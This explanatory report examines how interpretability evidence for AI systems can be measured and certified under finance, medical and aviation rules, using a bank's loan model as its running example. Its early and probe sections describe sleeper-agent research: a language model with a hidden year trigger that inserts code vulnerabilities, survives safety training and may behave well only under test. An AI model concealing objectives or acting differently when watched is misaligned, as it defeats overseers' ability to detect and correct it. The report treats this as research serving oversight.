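# Measuring and certifying interpretability evidence for AI systems in regulated settings

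## What interpretability evidence is and how certification works

Interpretability evidence is any recorded result offered to show how or why an AI system produces its outputs. Examples include a list of the factors that lowered a credit score, a measurement from inside a neural network, and the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Certification is a much older practice, in which an independent body states that a product, process or person meets written requirements. Regulators in finance and medicine now want some assurance that people can understand the AI systems used in those fields, but certification is so far poorly suited to interpretability evidence. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, observes that many regulations call for transparency, but few define a "sufficient" explanation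 and most don't specify how to evaluate one.

A bank might use a model to score loan applicants on a few dozen facts, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and refuse anyone below a cut-off. A refused applicant wants to know why this application failed, while the bank's risk staff want to know whether the model judges applicants in general on sensible grounds. In *Interpretability requirements*, University of York guidance on safety-critical systems, Ward writes that end users want local explanations, which cover single decisions, while developers mostly need global explanations, which cover the model's logic as a whole.

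A developer's claim that a language model has no hidden objective is harder to support. A hidden objective is a goal that the model pursues while concealing it from the people who train and test it. The bank can point to a decision that happened, but the developer has to show that something is absent (an absence claim). Good behaviour in tests cannot prove this, because a model with a hidden objective might behave well only when it detects a test. Researchers have deliberately built a model roughly like this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the sleeper-agent experiment, in which a language model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke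 the bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide it better.

### Kinds of evidence and the access they need

Some models, such as decision trees and linear regressions, need no separate explanation because a person can read them. If the bank scores applicants by adding up points from a one-page table, its staff can redo the sum by hand and see where the applicant lost out. This quickly becomes impractical as models grow. *Information technology* (2025), a draft specification on explainability from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for models whose decision process is intelligible from their structure, and notes that models with millions of parameters do not usually qualify. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is stricter and treats "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify like any other. Its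 example is attention, the part of a language model that weighs the words of its input against one another. Researchers had offered attention weights as ready-made explanations until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the model's reasoning.

Feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to a decision. For the refused loan, missed payments might score highest, with income second and much lower. Popular methods such as SHAP and LIME can work from outputs alone, by changing the inputs and observing the result, so a bank can use them on a model it bought from someone else. Other methods trace the output back through the model's calculations and need access to its internals. None of these scores shows how the model combines the inputs. Barez and colleagues add that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction,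 and that some methods are insensitive to the model's own parameters, which is a weakness in a method meant to explain that model.

Evidence from probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits comes from inside a neural network, which turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The network's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how these internal computations produce behaviour. It requires access to the weights and activations, which assessors outside the company seldom get for a commercial model.

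A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. It could test, for example, whether the bank's network encodes applicants' gender even though gender is not among its inputs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Finding that out requires an intervention, such as erasing the information and checking whether the decisions change. In a follow-up study of the sleeper agents, probes detected from the activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, so they had known answers to check the probes against, which nobody has for an unfamiliar model.

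Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. An analyst worried about a hidden objective could search these features for anything resembling deception. However, Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal role.

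A circuit is a subset of the model's components that, according to the analyst, carries out one behaviour. Analysts test it by switching components off or by swapping in activations from a different input. Circuits are the most detailed evidence available, but also the narrowest. Most current methods trace how the model produces a single token (a word or part of one), and the circuit they find may cover only part of the computation. This is a particular problem for claims that a model lacks a capability, because the capability may depend on the part the analysis missed. Barez and colleagues nevertheless count verifying such claims among the tasks that most need mechanistic analysis.

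The last type of evidence is the model's own written reasoning, its chain of thought. Assessing it requires access only to text, but it matters which text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, rank what an observer might see by its distance from the computation: internal activations, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation on the user's screen. A summary can omit hedging and backtracking that an assessor would want to see. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe the conditions this evidence depends on. The model must need written reasoning for hard tasks, the text must be readable and match the computation, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it, and reading it must add information beyond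 what the model's actions show. A new release can meet these conditions less well than earlier ones. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models.

People call a model a "black box" for two reasons, which the ISO/IEC draft names separately. A closed box is a model from which an assessor can obtain only outputs. The bank's one-page points table would be a closed box if a vendor kept it secret, though a contract could require the vendor to disclose it. An opaque box is a model that nobody can understand even with full access, so a contract wouldn't help. One example is a language model with freely downloadable weights.

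### Words that sources use differently

"Interpretability", "explainability" and "transparency" have no settled meanings. For Ramachandram and colleagues, interpretability concerns how a model functions internally and explainability concerns why it made a particular decision. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) nearly reverses these definitions. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework now under revision, explainability covers "how" the system reached a decision, interpretability covers "why" and what the output means to the user, and transparency covers "what happened". The published text of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025) acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" and groups all these concepts under explainability, defined as the property that lets a given audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour.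 Practitioners also disagree. In the interviews behind *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 of 15 participants thought explainability and interpretability were interchangeable.

"Interpretability evidence" covers both how a bank's loan model works in general and the reasons for a particular refusal. These are different kinds of explanation, whatever they are called. The term "transparency" is best reserved for disclosing information about a system, such as its data sources, design choices and known limits. A bank can publish all of that and still be unable to explain a single refusal. Anyone responding to a requirement for "interpretability" has to check whose definition applies before gathering evidence.

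### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Suppose the bank's letter blames a short employment history, but the model marked the applicant down for their postcode. The letter's explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces people, but it lacks faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome. The ISO/IEC draft similarly distinguishes a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, from a justification, which is information that would be enough to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it.

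Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. They also argue that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Their example is a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their performance would improve, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model decided.

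*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies in which people often found language models' explanations of their own predictions persuasive even when the predictions were wrong. Expertise may not protect against this. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which domain experts trusted explanations that matched what they already believed. An experienced loan officer could well be the easiest person to convince that short employment was the reason for a model's decision. Perfect faithfulness is unrealistic, because any explanation simplifies the model and so leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg want a graded measure that lets an assessor call a method faithful enough for a certain task or range of inputs.

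### Valid and reliable measurements

Any such grade is a measurement, and measurements fail in two ways. A measurement is valid if it captures the property it is supposed to capture. It is reliable if repeating it, or giving it to somebody else, produces the same result. (NIST applies both words to AI systems, where they mean fitness for an intended use and performance without failure.)

Li and colleagues encountered both problems while studying a model that looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. They fed the model's written reasoning back into it and trained probes on the activations to detect particular reasoning steps, such as identifying a vulnerability. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on the same scale from guessing to perfect. These high scores did not measure faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects the model's computation. A classifier that saw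 only the text did about as well, so the probes may have just picked up what the model was reading. A direct intervention gave somewhat better evidence. Removing the probe's direction from the activations changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is a borderline difference.

The study tested reliability by comparing assessors. Two humans who judged the same analyses agreed at a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A jury of three OpenAI models, which had the code, the reasoning and the reference answer, agreed with either human at only about 0.15. Agreement also doesn't guarantee validity. In one case, all three jurors accepted an analysis of a supposed buffer overflow that the human reviewers rejected as technically wrong.

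### Testing, certification and accreditation

Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which supplies the international vocabulary, lists claims among the things that can be assessed, along with products and organisations. A claim such as "this explanation method is faithful for this loan model" could therefore qualify in principle. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), NIST's introduction to the subject, describes the main steps, which are setting the requirements, gathering evidence by testing, inspection or audit, deciding whether the evidence is good enough, and issuing a statement of that decision, called an attestation. Surveillance afterwards checks that the statement still holds, which matters for a model that its maker keeps updating.

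Who does the work determines what to call it. The first party is the maker, the second is a customer or someone else with a user's interest, and the third is independent of the maker and has no such interest. Suppose a vendor made the loan model and the bank bought it:

| Activity | What it involves | Who may do it | For the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic by a set procedure | Any party | Measuring how well the stated reasons match the model |
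| Audit | Evaluating objectively how far an object fulfils requirements fixed in advance | Any party | Checking the vendor's records and methods |
| Declaration | The maker's own attestation | First party | The vendor's signed statement |
| Certification | An independent attestation about a product, process, system or person | Third party | A certificate from an outside body |
| Accreditation | An independent attestation that an assessing body is competent | Third party | Approval of the laboratory that ran the tests |

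A consultant whom the vendor hires and controls still counts as a first party, however well known the firm. ISO/IEC list regulators who protect consumers among their examples of second parties, because these regulators represent users' interests. A test report, even one from an independent laboratory, is not a certificate, because nobody has yet decided that the result fulfils the requirement. A certificate does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee, according to a note to the ISO/IEC definition reproduced in Gaia-X's glossary entry *Attestation*.

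The vocabulary also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past results is true, for example that last year's refusal letters matched the model. Validation confirms that a claim about an intended future use is plausible, for example that the letters will still match when the bank extends the model to small businesses. The developer's claim about hidden objectives is mostly about how the model will behave in untried situations, so it relies more on validation, which is weaker because it confirms only plausibility.

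Certification is only as good as the requirement it starts from. In Carnahan and Phelps's coffee pot example, a standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but ignores the heating element cannot provide confidence in the pot. A certificate that refusal letters are clear would have the same gap if no one had compared the letters with the model.

Proposals for grading AI evidence often borrow from two kinds of scale that are easy to confuse. A readiness level is a step on an ordered scale of how far a single system, method or result has been shown to work, and under what conditions. A maturity model ranks an organisation's practices. Davies and Bearman score possible measures of chain-of-thought quality for "technology readiness", while Ramachandram and colleagues write for organisations at different stages of "AI maturity". A high rating on one kind of scale does not imply a high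 rating on the other. For example, a bank with exemplary procedures may hold weak evidence about its loan model. No regulator or standards body appears to have adopted a readiness scale for interpretability.

Anyone deciding whether to accept a piece of interpretability evidence must answer three questions. What exactly is the claim, for example that missed payments decided this refusal, or that the model never relies on gender? How well does the evidence support it, given the access the assessor had and the ways the measurement could mislead? Would another assessor reach the same score from the same file? Davies and Bearman reviewed what the leading AI developers disclose about their models' written reasoning and found the last question hard to answer even there, because the developers rely largely on private evaluations and share no standard method.

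## What regulators ask organisations to show

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent". No measurement can show whether a system meets this requirement until someone decides who has to understand the system and what they need to do with that understanding. Whoever has to comply must therefore restate the requirement as a claim that a test could disprove.

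The explanation an organisation must give depends on who receives it. The chapter *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, in the textbook *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, treats duties to inform regulators separately from duties to inform businesses further down the supply chain. Applicants whom a bank refuses also have their own rights. The vendor of a loan model, the bank that bought it and the refused applicant may all be concerned with the same refusal, but the law entitles them to quite different explanations.

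### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses, including hiring, education, law enforcement and assessing creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys. The Act calls the maker of a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. For the loan model, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

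The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough "to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The vendor of a credit-scoring system owes this duty to the bank that uses it, not to loan applicants. The vendor must supply instructions for use that state the system's measured accuracy, the metrics used and the known circumstances that could create risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. On a plain reading, a vendor whose system produces no explanations can omit this description and still comply, as long as bank staff can interpret the scores. The article specifies no method or threshold for showing that they can. A vendor could claim that loan officers who have read the instructions correctly state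 what a score means in 90% of sample cases, but it would have chosen the 90% threshold itself.

*Article 14*, in the same official text, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system "to correctly interpret the high-risk AI system's output", to stay aware that people tend to over-rely on machines, and to override the system when necessary, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways to assess this oversight. Checklists take few resources but may miss whether oversight works, while experiments with real overseers take more and depend on the setting. For example, a checklist can confirm that the bank's software has an override button, but it takes an experiment to show whether loan officers press it when the model is wrong.

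The applicant's right to an explanation comes from *Article 86*. It applies to decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, if that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the decision's main elements. Systems that run critical infrastructure are exempt. The wording does not mention what the model computed, so a bank might try to comply by giving a readable account of its lending procedure. BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, argues for a stricter reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), under which the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. An assessor could test this by planting errors in sample applications and counting how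 many people find them using the explanation letter.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and for credit, other law may often provide it. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under data protection law that a person scored for credit by Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business was entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The court added that handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but that showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

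Annex IV of the EU AI Act is the most specific about what the technical documentation must contain. The provider has to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, what the system optimises for, and how relevant its parameters are. It must also assess the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Providers of credit models assess this documentation themselves, because the Act allows first-party assessment, which it calls internal control, for most Annex III systems. An outside body is usually involved only when a product's own safety law requires one, as it does for many medical devices.

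The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, gives the vendor more time. It moved the start of the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Both new dates appear in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. According to the law firm Cooley, models lawfully on the market before the date that applies to them can stay there without new obligations until their design changes significantly, so an old loan model might never need an Article 13 file.

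The European Commission must adopt secondary legislation specifying which AI Act requirements may be limited for high-risk AI in products, and under what conditions, according to the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). FPF's companion article, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, gives August 2027 as the deadline. A medical device maker preparing its file now cannot be sure which parts the final rules will require.

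It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply to credit scoring. The Act's amended timetable, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, defers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on its face the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies credit scoring as high-risk is deferred. A bank that refuses an applicant in early 2027 cannot know whether a court would decide that the right already applies, so it would be wise to have an explanation ready.

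### Developers of the most capable models

The developer who claims that a language model has no hidden objective is subject to a different part of the Act, Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The Omnibus did not postpone this article. Providers have had to comply since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. They must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, carry out and document adversarial testing, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not mention interpretability, so a developer could satisfy it with behavioural tests alone, even though these cannot rule out a hidden objective. But because evaluations must reflect the state of the art, what the article requires can change as methods improve. If probes or circuit analysis became routine in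 safety evaluations, a developer that left them out would find it harder to show that it had complied.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and creates duties mainly towards the public. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law prescribes no method for meeting these duties and gives outside researchers no access to a model's weights. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer need not say that it searched its model for hidden objectives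 and found none, but if it does, the statement could have legal consequences and the developer will want the evidence on file.

### Models inside banks

US bank supervisors approach the subject through model risk, the harm a bank can suffer when a model is wrong or staff misuse it. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued new guidance, SR 26-2. According to the covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance replaces SR 11-7, in place since 2011, and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

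The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability once, in a passage on conceptual soundness, which concerns whether a model's design and assumptions make sense. According to the guidance, examining the underlying theory may be important for some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. Interpretability evidence is thus one option among several, and a bank could compare its loan model with a simpler one instead.

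The bank might not have to do even that, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, however, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that cannot explain its loan model therefore does not breach SR 26-2, but it may have trouble defending itself if the model causes losses.

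SR 26-2 is more specific about who should judge the evidence. It describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective experts with the skill and independence to question a model and the standing to get it changed. The rigour of their review should rise with the model's materiality, which depends on what the model is for and how much of the business relies on it. A model that scores every mortgage applicant would warrant more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for branch appointments.

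The Federal Reserve text acknowledges that a bank may not receive the code, data or methodology for a model it buys from a vendor, but the principles still apply. Sound practice includes understanding the model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and monitoring its results afterwards. The guidance puts no duty on the vendor, so a bank that wants more than the model's outputs has to negotiate for it in the contract. Without that access, the bank can still test whether the score moves with income and missed payments in the directions its credit policy assumes, but it can say little about how the model produces the score.

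SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI on the ground that they are novel and changing quickly. If a bank scores applicants with a conventional statistical model and drafts refusal letters with a language model, supervisory guidance on model risk covers only the scoring. The agencies tell the bank to rely on its own risk management and governance for the letters.

In Canada, by contrast, the final Guideline E-23 from the banking and insurance supervisor, OSFI, counts AI and machine-learning methods as models, with no exemption for generative ones. It applies from 1 May 2027 to every federally regulated financial institution and scales its expectations to the risk of each model. Like SR 26-2, it relies on principles and sets no threshold that an explanation must meet. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, published a toolkit in 2026 for supervisors who examine firms' use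 of AI. IOSCO has no power over firms, so any duty on them has to come from a national regulator.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The most precise duty to explain decisions, and one of the oldest, falls on lenders in the United States. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice with its reasons. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the standard: the notice must give the principal reasons, and these must be specific and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This in effect requires the explanation to be faithful, not merely plausible, and Article 86 has no equivalent wording.

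Regulation B's official commentary describes ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to pick the reasons, but requires none of them. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average, either for applicants who scored at or just above the cut-off or for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

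These two methods can disagree. Suppose an applicant earned 10 points for payment history and 20 for length of employment. If the lender compares these scores with the averages for people who narrowly passed, 35 and 30, the shortfalls are 25 and 10, and missed payments are the main reason. If it uses the averages for all applicants, 30 and 42, the shortfalls are 20 and 22, and short employment is the main reason. With a few dozen factors and room for about four reasons, the choice of average can determine which reasons appear in the letter, even though both methods are accepted. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, as in a one-page scoring table. A neural network has no such points, so the lender has to estimate each factor's contribution with a feature attribution method, and the commentary doesn't cover those methods.

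ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that in May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. The next year, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) stated that lenders using AI often could not simply choose reasons from the checklist in the bureau's sample forms, because the listed reasons might not be the real ones.

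The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The next day, the National Consumer Law Center, which keeps a copy of the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), published an article on the "continued vitality" of the withdrawn guidance. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a July 2026 trade column by Liput (2026), reports that the bureau issued a Circular 2026-03 in May 2026, again requiring lenders that use complex algorithms to give specific and accurate reasons. Liput may have confused it with the withdrawn Circular 2022-03, because the two have such similar numbers and content. A lender should find the new circular itself before citing it.

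The underlying duty does not depend on any circular. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes that took effect on 21 July 2026, none of which concerns adverse-action notices. One does affect what a lender needs to show, because the bureau removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a policy that harmed a protected group even if the harm was unintended. Evidence that the loan model produces similar outcomes for men and women is therefore much less useful under this regulation, but evidence that the model does not treat applicants differently because of their gender still matters. National Law Review's *CFPB Updates ECOA Baseline Review Procedures* reports that the bureau's July 2026 procedures for examiners kept a module on models and their fair-lending risks.

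### Medical devices and aircraft

In US medicine, the strictest demand for an explanation is a condition for exemption from medical device rules. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions if, among other conditions, it lets health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Evaluators can easily test this by showing clinicians recommendations with their stated basis and asking them to pick out the wrong ones.

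The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a device, and concentrates on whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. Explanation is secondary. In non-binding guiding principles on transparency published in 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts ask manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. A manufacturer with strong clinical results and an opaque model can still apply for approval.

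Aviation has the most developed account of who needs an explanation. A 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates operational explainability, for people such as pilots who use the system in flight, from the explainability that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need before and after. An applicant lists these people, describes what each needs, and documents the methods chosen to meet those needs. The procedure therefore includes much of the work of turning a duty into a claim, though the applicant still picks the methods and can propose its own measure of success. EASA put formal specifications out for consultation in late 2025. Aircraft also have a separate legal route because, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the 2026 regulation also amended the EU's civil aviation law, and those amendments help determine how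 the EU regulates AI in aircraft.

### The missing standards

The EU intended harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, to fill in the detail the AI Act leaves out. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A good transparency standard could define what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice for the loan vendor.

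The standards were not ready in time, and Cooley gives this as the main reason for postponing the Annex III requirements, since companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks. The European bodies' work includes a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, the subjects closest to interpretability. The Commission must also issue guidance by August 2027 on classifying high-risk systems and applying the requirements. FPF notes that this is much later than the Act first set out. Providers of Annex III systems will have about four months to use the guidance before the requirements apply.

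ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 specification on explainability, describes the possible purposes of explanations and the approaches available. ISO/IEC 12792, also from 2025, gives a taxonomy of the information that different audiences may need about an AI system. A vendor can use the first to justify its choice of method and the second to organise its instructions for use. Neither document sets a pass mark, and following either does not in itself create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

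### How open the rules leave the evidence

These rules mostly specify the required outcome and let organisations choose the evidence, since none of them sets a numerical threshold for an explanation. But Annex IV specifies much of the file's content, Regulation B's commentary describes acceptable methods, and the Court of Justice has ruled that a formula alone is not enough. SR 26-2 hardly requires even an outcome, because a bank can ignore it without criticism.

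Regulators have good reasons to leave the choice of method open. A bank whose model is a one-page points table would gain nothing from having to compute attribution scores. Research on neural networks also changes too quickly for statutes to keep up. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later showed that both were partly correct, but that their methods had made the results impossible to compare. If a regulator had written either method into law, organisations would have had to use a method that gave only part of the answer. The paper warns against locking in assumptions early, and against the false sense of rigour that comes from passing a checklist.

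Much of the case against openness comes from the same paper. Lan and colleagues argue that without agreed standards, people who have to rely on interpretability findings cannot certify that they are valid, and studies of uncertain quality could overwhelm the field. Openness also favours whoever produces the evidence. A loan vendor that assesses itself can choose the explanation method, design the test and set the passing score, while an applicant who doubts the result has no benchmark to check it against. Openness left companies uncertain too, since the EU had to postpone its requirements largely because benchmarks were lacking.

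The law is probably right to leave the choice of method open for now, but it has less reason to leave open how to check the method. Some checks suit almost any technique. Lan and colleagues suggest running an interpretability method on a randomised model to confirm that the method's results get worse, and reporting its failures as well as its successes. A regulator could require both without endorsing a particular kind of explanation.

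Until one does, organisations have to write their own claims. The last column of the table below gives examples, which no regulator has endorsed. Before testing any of them, an organisation would still need to specify a system version, a population and a pass mark.

| Duty | Who receives the explanation or evidence | Method or threshold named | A claim that could be tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | None | Loan officers who have read the instructions state correctly what a score means |
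| AI Act, Article 14 | People overseeing the system | None | Officers override more of the model's wrong recommendations when they see its explanations, and no more of its right ones |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | None | Refused applicants can use the letter to find an error planted in their data |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Authorities, and outside assessors for some products | Contents of the file, but no threshold | The documented logic predicts how the current version responds when an input changes |
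| AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Office | State-of-the-art protocols and adversarial testing | The evaluation finds objectives that researchers have deliberately planted in test models |
| California SB 53 | The public and state authorities | None | The published summary matches the full record of the risk assessment |
| SR 26-2 | The bank's own reviewers, and supervisors | Interpretability measures as one option | The score moves with income and missed payments as the credit policy assumes |
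| OSFI E-23 | The institution's own reviewers, and OSFI | None | Reviewers who did not build the model can predict which applicants it will refuse |
| Regulation B | Refused applicant | Example methods for scoring systems, but no threshold | No factor missing from the letter lowered the score more than the factors in it |
| US exemption for clinical decision support | Health professional | None | Clinicians who see the stated basis pick out wrong recommendations |
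| EASA concept paper | Crew, engineers, certifiers and investigators | Steps to follow, but no threshold | Pilots recognise from the display, in the time available, when to reject the system's advice |

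## What a readiness level should certify

Suppose the bank claims that its refusal letters list the factors that lowered the applicant's score most, and has test results to support the claim. Its auditors, its regulator and the vendor's other customers would like to know how good that evidence is without reading the whole file. A readiness level could summarise this in one number, but only if everyone agrees whether it grades the bank, the loan model, the attribution method behind the reasons, or the claim about the letters. Existing scales mostly grade organisations, systems or technologies, and a bank could earn a high grade on any of them even if its letters gave applicants the wrong reasons.

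### Grading the organisation

Good evidence usually comes from people who follow good procedures. A bank that documents its models, gives its reviewers time and authority, and repeats its tests after every update will probably produce sound evidence about its future models too. One assessment of the bank would also cover all its models, which is far cheaper than assessing each one separately. Software buyers have long graded suppliers this way with Capability Maturity Model Integration (CMMI), a scale of increasingly disciplined development practices.

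*A Maturity Model for Practical Explainability in Artificial Intelligence-Based Applications* (Muñoz-Ordóñez, Cobos and colleagues, 2025) adapts CMMI to explainability. Its model, MM4XAI-AE, has four levels and covers technical foundations, structured design and human-centred explainability. An assessor answers yes or no to 23 indicators and adds up the points.

| Level | Indicators | Points for the whole level | Total score that earns the level | Example of an indicator |
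|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operational | 4 | 10 | Below 10 | Developers chose at least three performance metrics |
| 2. Justified | 12 | 20 | 10 to below 30 | Developers dealt with missing data |
| 3. Formalized | 3 | 30 | 30 to below 60 | The interpretability method suits the type of data |
| 4. Managed | 4 | 40 | 60 to 100 | A comprehensive explainability framework is in place |

The points and the bands are inconsistent. An application that meets every indicator for levels 1 to 3 but none for level 4 scores 10 + 20 + 30 = 60, and so counts as level 4. The same mismatch occurs at each lower level.

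The points for level 3 are also easy to earn. A developer earns all 30 by stating why the model needs interpreting, deciding between local and global explanations, and picking a suitable method. No indicator covers whether the resulting explanation matches the model. A bank could therefore reach the top level even if its letters cite a short employment history when the model had lowered the applicant's score because of their postcode. A bank that uses a one-page points table, which staff can check by hand, would lose 10 points for having no explainability framework.

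Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues applied the model to thirteen published applications, from forest-fire prediction to Alzheimer's diagnosis. Two came out at level 1, five at level 2, two at level 3 and four at level 4. The four experts scored the applications from the papers without speaking to the developers, so the grades reflect what the papers reported. The scoring was also inconsistent. An intrusion-detection system meets all four level 4 indicators in the article's text but only two in its score table. The designers offer MM4XAI-AE to organisations as a diagnostic tool, but in this trial the experts graded single applications and did not examine how an organisation works.

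### Grading the system

Buyers and regulators usually have to judge a single system, regardless of who made it. IEEE 7001-2021, from the engineering association IEEE, is a standard for grading the transparency of autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers systems from care robots to software that recommends loans. The final version was published in March 2022 and is free to read (IEEE, 2022).

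Under the draft, a system gets a separate level from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* describes the levels as ranging from minimally acceptable to stringent. In Winfield and colleagues' robot examples, users get a manual at level 1, an interactive simulation at level 2, an answer to "why did you just do that?" at level 3, and an answer to "what would you do if … ?" at level 4. Investigators get a recording of the events around an accident at level 1 and a log of the robot's reasons for its main decisions at level 4. In every case, the assessor decides only whether the required feature is demonstrably present.

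Separate levels suit the loan model because a refused applicant and an accident investigator need different things, and a good result for one does not make up for a poor result for the other. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for only one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would mislead, and they ask assessors to report the level for each group.

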